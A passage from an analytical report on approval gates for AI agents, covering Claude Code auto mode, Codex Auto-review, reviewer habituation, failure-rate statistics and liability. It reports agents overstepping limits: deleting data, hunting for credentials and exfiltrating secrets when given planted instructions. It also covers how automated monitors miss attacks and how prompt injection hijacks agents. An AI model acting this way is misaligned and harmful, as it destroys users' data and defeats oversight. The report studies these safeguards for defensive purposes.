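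Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how risky their tasks were. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged, which Anthropic doesn't give for each mode. If there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones, then 63 manual and 72 automatic sessions would contain serious harm, and the automated check would look slightly worse.

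"Manual approval" also doesn't always mean that a person read a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. The comparison is a reasonable guide to how manual approval works in practice, but it doesn't reliably show how well people stop harmful actions when they read the request.

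Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run single commands. If almost all commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would reject even fewer, so the low rate alone doesn't show that users approve commands without checking them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they exercise judgement when asked what they want done. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, describes people revising plans with an agent to steer it away from mistakes.

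Reviewing an agent's plan is a limited safeguard. People may reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because it is dangerous, and a plan can't list actions the agent only decides on later. A plan to fix PocketOS's login probably wouldn't have included deleting a storage volume.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that reviewers become less careful over months of ordinary work. They studied 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents in public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments per review fell by 22% over the same span. A simpler comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

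They tested several innocent explanations for the rise in approval. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, but hardly rose with the calendar date after accounting for experience. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, so later ones were not obviously easier to review. Reviewers' approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general.

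None of these controls accounts for possible improvements in the agents' code. Developers updated the agents during 2025, so reviewers may have been right to approve more and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) confirmed the rise in the same data but described it as small. It also found that the comments people did write had not become less specific or less varied. The study had no record of later defects, which would best show whether reviewers had grown careless. Even in the latest tenth, reviewers approved well under half of the changes, so code review remains much more demanding than clicking through permission prompts.

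### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The blame may be far out of proportion to the control the person had.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, the reading operators relied on was misleading, and managers had for weeks put up with the blocked filters that led to the accident.

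In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver. The driver was looking down before the crash, so she may well have deserved some blame. But Elish argues that people are known to be bad at a job that consists only of taking over in an emergency.

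Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault except from patients who felt pain, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. This suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and they appear to have been able to stop it. An approval prompt makes an operator appear able to stop an action, because it leaves a record that they approved it.

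Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few selected accidents can't show how common the pattern is. The mock jurors who shifted an AI system's share of fault to its user give Elish's idea some support. Grigorev's case fits it less well, because he taught people to use the tool involved and had ignored the agent's advice.

An employee who clicks "approve" will rarely pay damages, but may lose their job over it. A freelancer or small business owner is in a worse position because the loss falls on their own business.

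The experiments suggest that an approval should count against someone only if the prompt showed what the action would do and the person had the time and knowledge to judge it. A firm that gives an employee 500 requests a day can't reasonably expect careful answers to all of them. After Anthropic's results, a developer that relies on frequent prompts as its main safeguard will find it harder to claim that it expected them to stop most dangerous actions.

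### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system and the business that deploys it. Suppose a firm buys an agent for screening job applicants, a high-risk use. Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The recruiter overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its results, and override or stop it. The provider must also help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

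The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build them into the product or specify steps for the deployer. Under Article 26, the hiring firm must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and appoint competent overseers and support them. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

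Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, monitoring and a stop button could be enough if they suit the risk. The Act also sets no maximum miss rate for reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically do what they require at every decision. It also argues that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, and that relying on agents gradually weakens the skills needed for oversight.

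An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery. Even then, the duties will not cover most coding and shopping agents. Until those dates, a European court deciding whether a firm supervised its agent properly will have to rely mainly on national negligence law.

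### A study that could settle the question

The missing experiment would randomly assign automated checks and human approval while people work on their own projects. An independent team could recruit businesses that already use agents and divide their sessions among four groups. In the first, a person would approve each action; in the second, an automated check would review it; in the third, both would. In the fourth, the check would handle routine actions, and a person would see only those that are hard to reverse, with a plain statement of the consequences.

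The researchers would plant dangerous requests and intercept them before they ran. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. The planted requests would have to be rare, perhaps one in several hundred, or people would start looking for them. Some should be obviously dangerous. Others should look dangerous only to someone who knows the project, like the one involving the accountant's folder of old drafts, because a person ought to have the advantage in those cases.

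The study would need to count the dangerous requests people missed, the harmless actions they refused, and the time they spent reviewing. It should also track real losses for several months. With separate groups and the usual statistical standards, about 500 planted requests per group would be enough to show whether adding a person raises the share blocked from 89% to 94%. Confirming a gain of 0.6 points would take about 46,000 per group, which is probably more than anyone would pay for.

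Approval would be a real safeguard if owners caught most of the harmful requests that only they could recognise, and a court could then fairly count a careless approval against them. But if owners missed most of these requests even when prompts were clear and infrequent, their approval should have little effect on who pays, and the developer or deployer that chose to rely on it should bear the loss.

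## How staged rollouts and the removal of approval gates are designed

If people stop few harmful actions at an approval gate, a developer has good reason to replace the gate. Removing it for every customer at once would expose them all to any undiscovered fault, so developers tend to use a staged rollout. They release an agent, or a new degree of autonomy, to successively larger groups or riskier tasks, and decide at each step whether to go further.

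### The parts of a staged rollout

Software companies have long released ordinary updates in stages. In a canary release, a company sends a new version to perhaps 1% of users and watches for crashes. It then either widens the release or puts the old version back. Many companies do this with feature flags, which are settings on their own servers that turn a function on or off without a new installation.

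Suppose a faulty update makes an agent destroy $5,000 worth of data in one in every 1,000 sessions, and customers run 100,000 sessions a day. A full release would cost them $500,000 on the first day, whereas a release to 1% of sessions would cost about $5,000. But staged rollouts suit agents less well than ordinary software, because a deleted file can go unnoticed for much longer than a crash, sometimes for weeks. Going back to the old version of the agent also doesn't restore the file.

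Whoever plans a staged rollout decides the order in which people get the agent and which actions it may take at each stage. The company's own staff usually get it first, then volunteers, and finally people who never asked for the change. It makes sense to begin with actions that are easy to reverse.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, Osmani (2026) suggests measuring how often people interrupt an agent, how much of its work needs redoing and how many defects escape review. He would raise an agent's autonomy only as evidence accumulates, giving more weight to whether people can check and undo the work than to how important it sounds. In his example, an agent rewriting a payment system can have more freedom, if the system has strong tests and changes are easy to undo, than one writing documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

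Finally, somebody needs the authority to pause or reverse the rollout, ideally with a numerical threshold for when to do it. A pause can apply to a single action, a session or the whole product.

### The release of auto mode

The best documented case is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It originally asked permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users could bypass all the checks, but then they had no protection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an intermediate step, a sandbox that keeps the agent's changes inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

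Auto mode gave most of the remaining approvals to an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. Anthropic warned that the check might allow some risky actions and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can't affect anything valuable. The company opened auto mode to everyone on 10 July.

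On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, as Hall reported that day in *PSA* (2026). Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review it. According to Anthropic's more recent documentation, auto mode is now the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and Team plans the following week.

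| Step | Who chose to drop the gate | Who carried the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action by default | Users who bypassed it | The user |
| March: preview | Customers who turned auto mode on | The customer who volunteered |
| July: available to everyone | Each user who turned it on | The user or their employer |
| August: default on individual and Team plans | Anthropic, unless the customer had set otherwise | The customer, even one who had never changed a setting |
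| Enterprise: opt-in, later default | Administrators, then Anthropic | The business |
| October: default in most Claude apps | Anthropic, unless the customer had set otherwise | The customer, who may have no technical training |

Anthropic's standard terms left most of the loss with the customer throughout, and third parties had no say at any step. The main change was who decided to do without approval. A business that lost data in April had chosen to turn on auto mode, but a freelancer who lost data in September might never have touched the setting, so it is harder to argue that she accepted the risk. Anthropic could reply that Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode, and that she could have returned to manual approval with two keystrokes.

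The October step has the weakest support because Anthropic's published test data cover only Claude Code. *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* promoted Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, with the promise "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." The October announcement doesn't list the apps it covers, but if Cowork is one of them, that promise no longer describes the default. But approval may be worth less to an office worker than to a programmer, since Anthropic argues that people without technical training shouldn't have to judge shell commands. It has relied more on running Cowork's code inside a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user selects, though the user still bears the risk to anything in them.

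### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the agent's actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with specific actions the user has already allowed. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder. Actions in both tiers run without a check. Anthropic reasons that programmers can review the edits with version control, software that keeps earlier copies of files. Someone who doesn't use version control bears the risk of unreviewed edits. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, fall into the third tier and go through an automated check.

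The check has two stages. A model first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. If the verdict is to block, the same model evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step, and Claude Code blocks the action only if the second verdict is also to block.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead to a wrong approval. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could hide instructions there. A separate filter scans that material before it reaches the agent.

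In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its log of internal incidents, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent lists the branches and tries to delete copies held on a shared server. The check blocks the deletion because it would be permanent, the request was vague, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent receives the reason and either finds a safer method or asks the user.

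Claude Code returns to human approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running as an unattended script, the program ends instead. According to the newer documentation, Claude Code also denies an action when Anthropic's server should have reviewed it but returned no verdict. These rules limit how long an agent can keep trying, but they don't prevent a single harmful action that the check allows.

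A user can authorise many of the blocked actions by asking for them specifically, but some remain forbidden in auto mode. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add its own forbidden actions. No mode automatically approves deleting a critical location such as the home folder, although users who have bypassed the other checks can also turn off the prompt for this.

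Some of the default rules cover actions that led to losses described earlier. The check should block an agent that meets a login error and searches other files for a token, as Crane says the PocketOS agent did. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists the kind of Terraform command that erased Grigorev's course platform among the blocked actions. Neither loss shows whether the design works, because PocketOS was using another company's agent and Grigorev's accident happened a month before auto mode existed. Grigorev had also approved the command, so he might have overridden a block.

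The check depends heavily on what the user asked for, so it is weak when somebody has deceived the user. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious request that looked like routine work. One step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the request 25 times, and the agent complied 24 times. The company concluded that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the connection, would have prevented this. Its later rule against sending secrets outside may help, but a model still has to recognise what is happening.

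### Test results and Anthropic's advice

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using. The full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The quick stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, so the second stage makes auto mode far less annoying.

The full check is also less safe than the quick stage alone. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full check missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users who write loosely may therefore be taken to have consented without realizing it. A court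 should probably give such consent little weight, for the same reason that it should discount approval of an unclear prompt.

Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, later spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the check, mostly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

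Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had studied while making its repairs, so it may be slightly flattering. If the check had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks, its new miss rate on them would be about

(12% × 0.5) + (88% × 0.02) ≈ 7.8%.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the check missed 11% of the planted commands. That figure doesn't measure how often the check fails in ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted. The March results also may not describe the current product, since Anthropic has replaced the checking model with a newer one.

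In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it repeated its advice to review such work by hand. The advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with the default, because a user who follows it has to notice that a task has become risky and switch modes in time. A user who forgets will bear most of the loss.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that have kept some approval gates of their own. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but approves each review that the agent writes of a colleague's code. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands outright. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages or emails without asking him. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software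 company Gusto, says "you're still responsible for what happens" and checks every action by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure.

These are success stories on Anthropic's own website, so they are weak evidence of how most customers behave. But the gates these engineers kept protect production systems and other people, so they reduce the risk to outsiders as well as to the business. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a rate of serious incidents at which the company would reverse the default. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers, and administrators can disable it for their organisations, but there is no public rule for when to do so.

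### Users who remove gates themselves

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic infers that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

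That is plausible, but removing the gates may itself explain some of the rise, since someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave early. An interruption would also come too late to stop an action as quick as the PocketOS deletion.

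By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because an agent can write a program to do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

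A user who bypasses the approval checks has the weakest case for compensation. But if a developer's own data show that many people have turned the approval prompts off, the developer can hardly call the resulting accidents unforeseeable. That could matter under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

Whether auto mode makes users safer depends on how they handled approvals before. Anthropic concedes that it is substantially safer for someone who had bypassed every check, but arguably less safe for someone who had carefully approved each action. Auto mode sets aside a user's broadest permission rules when it starts, which can restore a check the user had removed.

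The change of default didn't reach everyone equally, however. Claude Code left existing choices in place and at most asked those users once whether they wanted to switch. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 overreaching actions, 250 of them in sessions with no checks and 750 in sessions where people see prompts and stop 20% of these actions. The number that get through is

250 + (750 × 0.8) = 850.

If only the sessions with prompts move to auto mode, and the check misses 17%, the total falls to about 378. If the sessions that bypassed the checks move as well, it falls to 170. A developer that wants to reduce harm should therefore work hardest to persuade the people who had bypassed the checks to switch, although a new default is least likely to affect them.

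### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's staff had the same habits as Anthropic's customers. A sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". Staff also used the new feature heavily, so OpenAI bore some of the early risk itself.

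Codex lets an agent work freely inside a sandbox, and a second model reviews only requests to go beyond it, such as contacting a website or changing a file elsewhere. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but they went to the reviewing model instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer method, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

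OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests and denied 90.3% of artificial overreaching ones. These figures can't be compared directly with those for Anthropic's check, which caught 83% of a small set of real cases, because the two companies used different tests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can see the agent's visible messages and the results of its earlier actions, which Anthropic chose to hide from its check. This gives the reviewer more context but also exposes it to anything misleading in those messages.

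Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer considers the request again and may still refuse it. A record of the override is useful for deciding who should pay for a failure, because a user who has read the reason for a denial and overridden it has made a much clearer choice than one who clicked through a routine prompt.

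Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July. The company tested whether hidden instructions in outside content could hijack an agent, making 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode probably contributed little to the Claude result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no checks at all. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

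The user bears the risk of whatever happens inside the Codex sandbox, since no reviewer checks it. An agent could ruin the only copy of a project without asking to leave its folder. OpenAI also warns that testers misled the reviewer, and that Auto-review isn't a safeguard against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Spending limits for payment agents

As a simpler safeguard, an agent that spends money can have its own payment credential, so that it no longer has to use an employee's. The financial technology company Mercury launched cards that provide this in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) lists Ramp, Corpay and Sunrate among the other companies offering agents cards to pay suppliers, book travel and buy supplies.

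A separate card makes it easier to see which purchases the agent made and to cancel its access. If the card also has a spending limit, a business can cap its loss without predicting how the agent will fail. With a limit of *B* dollars a day and *t* days before anyone looks at the account, the agent can waste at most

*B* × *t*.

If a business limited an agent's spending to $200 a day and checked its purchases weekly, it would cap the loss at $1,400 between checks. The business could start with $50 a day at a single supplier and raise the limit after a month of correct purchases. Each increase is a stage in a rollout, and the business knows beforehand how much of its own money it is risking.

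The cap limits only the money the agent spends. If an agent orders the wrong $90 part and a factory stands idle for a day, the idle day could cost far more than the cap, and the factory's owner would probably bear that loss. A cap also works badly for expensive but ordinary purchases, because one high enough to allow a $900 flight also lets the agent book the wrong flight at that price.

For those purchases, approval may be worth keeping. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many consumers remain wary of giving agents the final say. Keeping it takes them little effort, because a shopping agent needs to ask only before it pays, whereas a coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times a day. Someone who buys three things a week is unlikely to tire of three prompts, and a prompt that shows the item, the price and the seller contains most of what the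 buyer needs to judge the purchase.

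## How much evidence justifies removing an approval gate

A month of correct purchases might persuade a business to raise its payment agent's spending limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements when performance data show that an agent is reliable. To follow that advice, a developer or deployer has to judge how often the agent would fail without the gate, and whether the gate prevents enough loss to be worth its cost.

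### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed *n* tasks without a failure. If it has a chance *p* of failing at each task, and the tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

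(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an agent that has completed 300 tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) used the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to caution surgeons about keyhole operations. None of the reports they examined recorded a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the report.

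Some approval systems stop asking after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They propose that each business decide what failure rate it can tolerate and calculate the required number of approvals from that rate. They find that this takes three to 15 times as much evidence. Their own gate keeps a separate record for each type of action on each resource, and it always requires approval for the 13 most severe of its 33 action types. Their company makes this gate, but the arithmetic applies to any approval gate.

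Rare failures need far longer records. The table shows what clean sessions reveal about a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

| Clean sessions | Chance that the failure would have appeared by then | Highest failure rate the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

A firm that runs 20 sessions a day, 250 days a year, would need six years to reach 30,000 sessions, while a developer with 2,000 such customers would pass that number on the first day.

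These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If a firm notices only half of its agent's failures, it needs 60,000 apparently clean sessions to reach the same bound. While the gate was in place, reviewers may also have stopped the agent's worst proposals, and the firm should count those as failures when it estimates how the agent would behave alone. If reviewers approved requests without reading them, a clean record means only that nobody has complained yet.

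*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a series of tests without failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer believes that an update has halved a failure rate, and 520 tests produce no failures. If the old rate was 1 in 100, that result is almost 14 times as likely under the halved rate as under the old one. If the old rate was 1 in 1,000, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so the tests barely support the developer's belief. More tests would help, unless the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In that case, extra tests mostly measure how it behaves under observation.

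### Two tests of auto mode

In the comparison Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attacks on each Claude model in auto mode succeeded. The attacks were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen.

If those attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the success rate below 3/720, or about 0.4%. But an attack that fails once may fail every time for the same reason. The ten runs of each scenario would then count as one, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale between these extremes, on which a group of perfectly correlated results counts as one observation. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded, could show where this test belongs on the scale. The repeated runs mostly duplicated one another if all 42 successes came from five scenarios,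 but were close to independent if they came from 40.

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access. Judging by that rate, OpenAI's reviewing model seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who tuned them against the current models might do better, and neither bound allows for that.

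Anthropic's other main result, that the full check missed 9 of 52 real overreaching actions (17%), comes from an even smaller sample. It is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The simplest textbook formula gives 7% to 28%, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred cases.

This range accounts only for sampling error. The way Anthropic found the cases may also have introduced bias, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed could not enter the sample, and the check may well miss a larger share of those.

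A miss rate for single actions can also understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a related point about tests of dangerous abilities, which typically measure single attempts, whereas an agent in use may make many. Claude Code returns to human approval after three blocks in a row. Suppose an agent tries three different ways of doing the same harmful thing, and the check has a 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is

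1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

The true figure would be closer to 17% if the check tends to judge all three attempts alike.

### Updates and new tasks

Suppose an agent has matched invoices to payments in 30,000 clean sessions, and its developer then replaces the underlying model. After 1,000 clean sessions with the new model, the firm can put the old model's failure rate below 1 in 10,000 but the new model's only below 1 in 333. The old record is also evidence about the new model if the two behave alike, but it can't show whether they do.

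Even without an update, an agent may not repeat a test result. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that testers normally assume repeated trials come from a stable process. This assumption is less reliable for agents because each step affects the next, so a small early difference can change the outcome.

If the firm gives its invoice agent a new task, such as making the payments, 30,000 sessions of matching are very little evidence of how often it will pay the wrong supplier. Kaur sets a general condition that test tasks must resemble the tasks an agent will meet in use, and that success must not depend on features peculiar to the test.

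Reading an agent's instructions is a poor substitute for a record of what it does. Taneja and Weber had an agent follow published "skills", files that explain how to do particular jobs, and recorded 144 commands. About 35% of them had a type of consequence that appeared in none of the skill's example code. A business that approved a skill after reading it would not have expected those consequences.

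Removing the gate can change the work. Anthropic reports that auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, and that Team and Enterprise users who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. If sessions contain five times as many actions and the risk per action stays the same, each session carries about five times the risk. A per-session failure rate measured with the gate in place would then greatly understate the risk.

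### The cost test

Even an agent with a known failure rate may or may not need a gate, depending on what a failure would cost. A gate is worth keeping when

*p* × *L* × *m* > *C*,

where *p* is now the chance that an action is dangerous, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *m* is the share of dangerous actions that the gate stops and that would otherwise get through, and *C* is the cost of one review.

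Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a review costs $0.50, which pays for 30 seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. A careful reviewer misses 5% of dangerous actions and an automated check misses 17%, so using the reviewer instead of the check stops another 12 in every 100. The gate pays for itself when

*L* > 0.50 / (0.0001 × 0.12),

or about $42,000. By this test, a $100,000 database deserves a reviewer and a $5,000 one doesn't.

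The result depends heavily on the reviewer. The reviewer assumed here is more careful than anyone in the experiments described earlier, where the best group blocked 76% of unsafe requests. The table changes only the reviewer and keeps the other assumptions. For Anthropic's paid testers, it uses the results of the experiment with planted commands.

| Who reviews | Extra dangerous actions stopped, per 100 | Loss above which the gate pays |
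|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer instead of the check | 12 | $42,000 |
| Careful reviewer as well as the check, if their mistakes are unrelated | 16 | $31,000 |
| Anthropic's testers as well as the check | 0.6 | $880,000 |
| Anthropic's testers instead of the check | None; many more get through | Never |

The choice also depends on the check's true miss rate, which is uncertain. If it is 9%, the careful reviewer is worth using instead of the check only for losses above $125,000. If it is 30%, the threshold falls to $20,000. The 52 cases are consistent with both rates, so a firm with $60,000 at stake can't be sure whether to keep the gate.

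A firm can keep the approval gate for some kinds of action and remove it for others. If one in 100 commands that delete live data is dangerous, carefully reviewing each one is worth the money if a dangerous command would cost more than about $420. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the cost of supervision from how often an agent reaches each kind of decision and which kinds require a person. Requiring approval less often saves money but exposes the firm to more of the agent's mistakes.

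The cost test treats each action separately, whereas one mistake can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model that allows for this. If *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* a measure of how strongly errors spread through later unreviewed actions, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*),

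provided the answer lies between 0 and 1. Suppose *h* is a third of *c*. If errors didn't spread, the firm should review nothing, because each review would cost three times the harm it prevented. With *β* at about 1.28, the formula gives 0.78, so the firm should still review roughly a fifth of actions. The model is conceptual and nobody has estimated *β* for real agents, but it explains why occasional review can make sense even when no single review seems to.

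### How liability changes the decision

The calculation so far counts the whole loss, whoever bears it, but a company deciding whether to keep a gate will count only its own share. If it bears a tenth of the loss, its threshold rises tenfold, to about $417,000. For the $100,000 database, a careful review costs $0.50 and prevents $1.20 of expected loss, but only $0.12 of that loss would fall on the company. The company will therefore remove the gate, even though the people affected would be better off as a group if it stayed.

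*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the general result that a party that pays for all the harm it causes will choose the level of care that minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents. If it pays for less, it will take too little care.

Dividing liability among several companies can therefore weaken supervision even when the victim receives full compensation. Suppose strict liability makes the developer, the deployer and the cloud host each pay a third of any loss. A review that costs $0.50 would save each of them $0.40, so none would pay for it alone. Shavell shows that the problem disappears if the companies act together, since the review saves them $1.20 in total. A contract could achieve this, but a small deployer that accepts standard terms cannot negotiate one.

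Negligence can work better than strict liability here. If the other companies have taken reasonable care, a company that carelessly removed the gate is liable for the entire loss, which gives it a reason to keep the gate. However, strict liability requires a court to measure only the harm. Under negligence, the court would also need to know what the review cost and how many dangerous actions it would have stopped, and the evidence for both is poor.

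Shavell also points out that the idea of a least-cost avoider, which this report has called the cheapest cost avoider, assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Supervision often takes two parties, because a developer has to write a clear prompt and a customer has to read it. Placing the whole loss on one leaves the other with less reason to do its part.

A developer can also have too little reason to remove a gate. When it sets the default, its customers spend the time on reviews, and it bears that cost mainly when they tire of the prompts and leave. If it owed the whole loss but bore only a tenth of the review cost, it would keep the gate for losses above about $4,200, and its customers would face many prompts that weren't worth answering.

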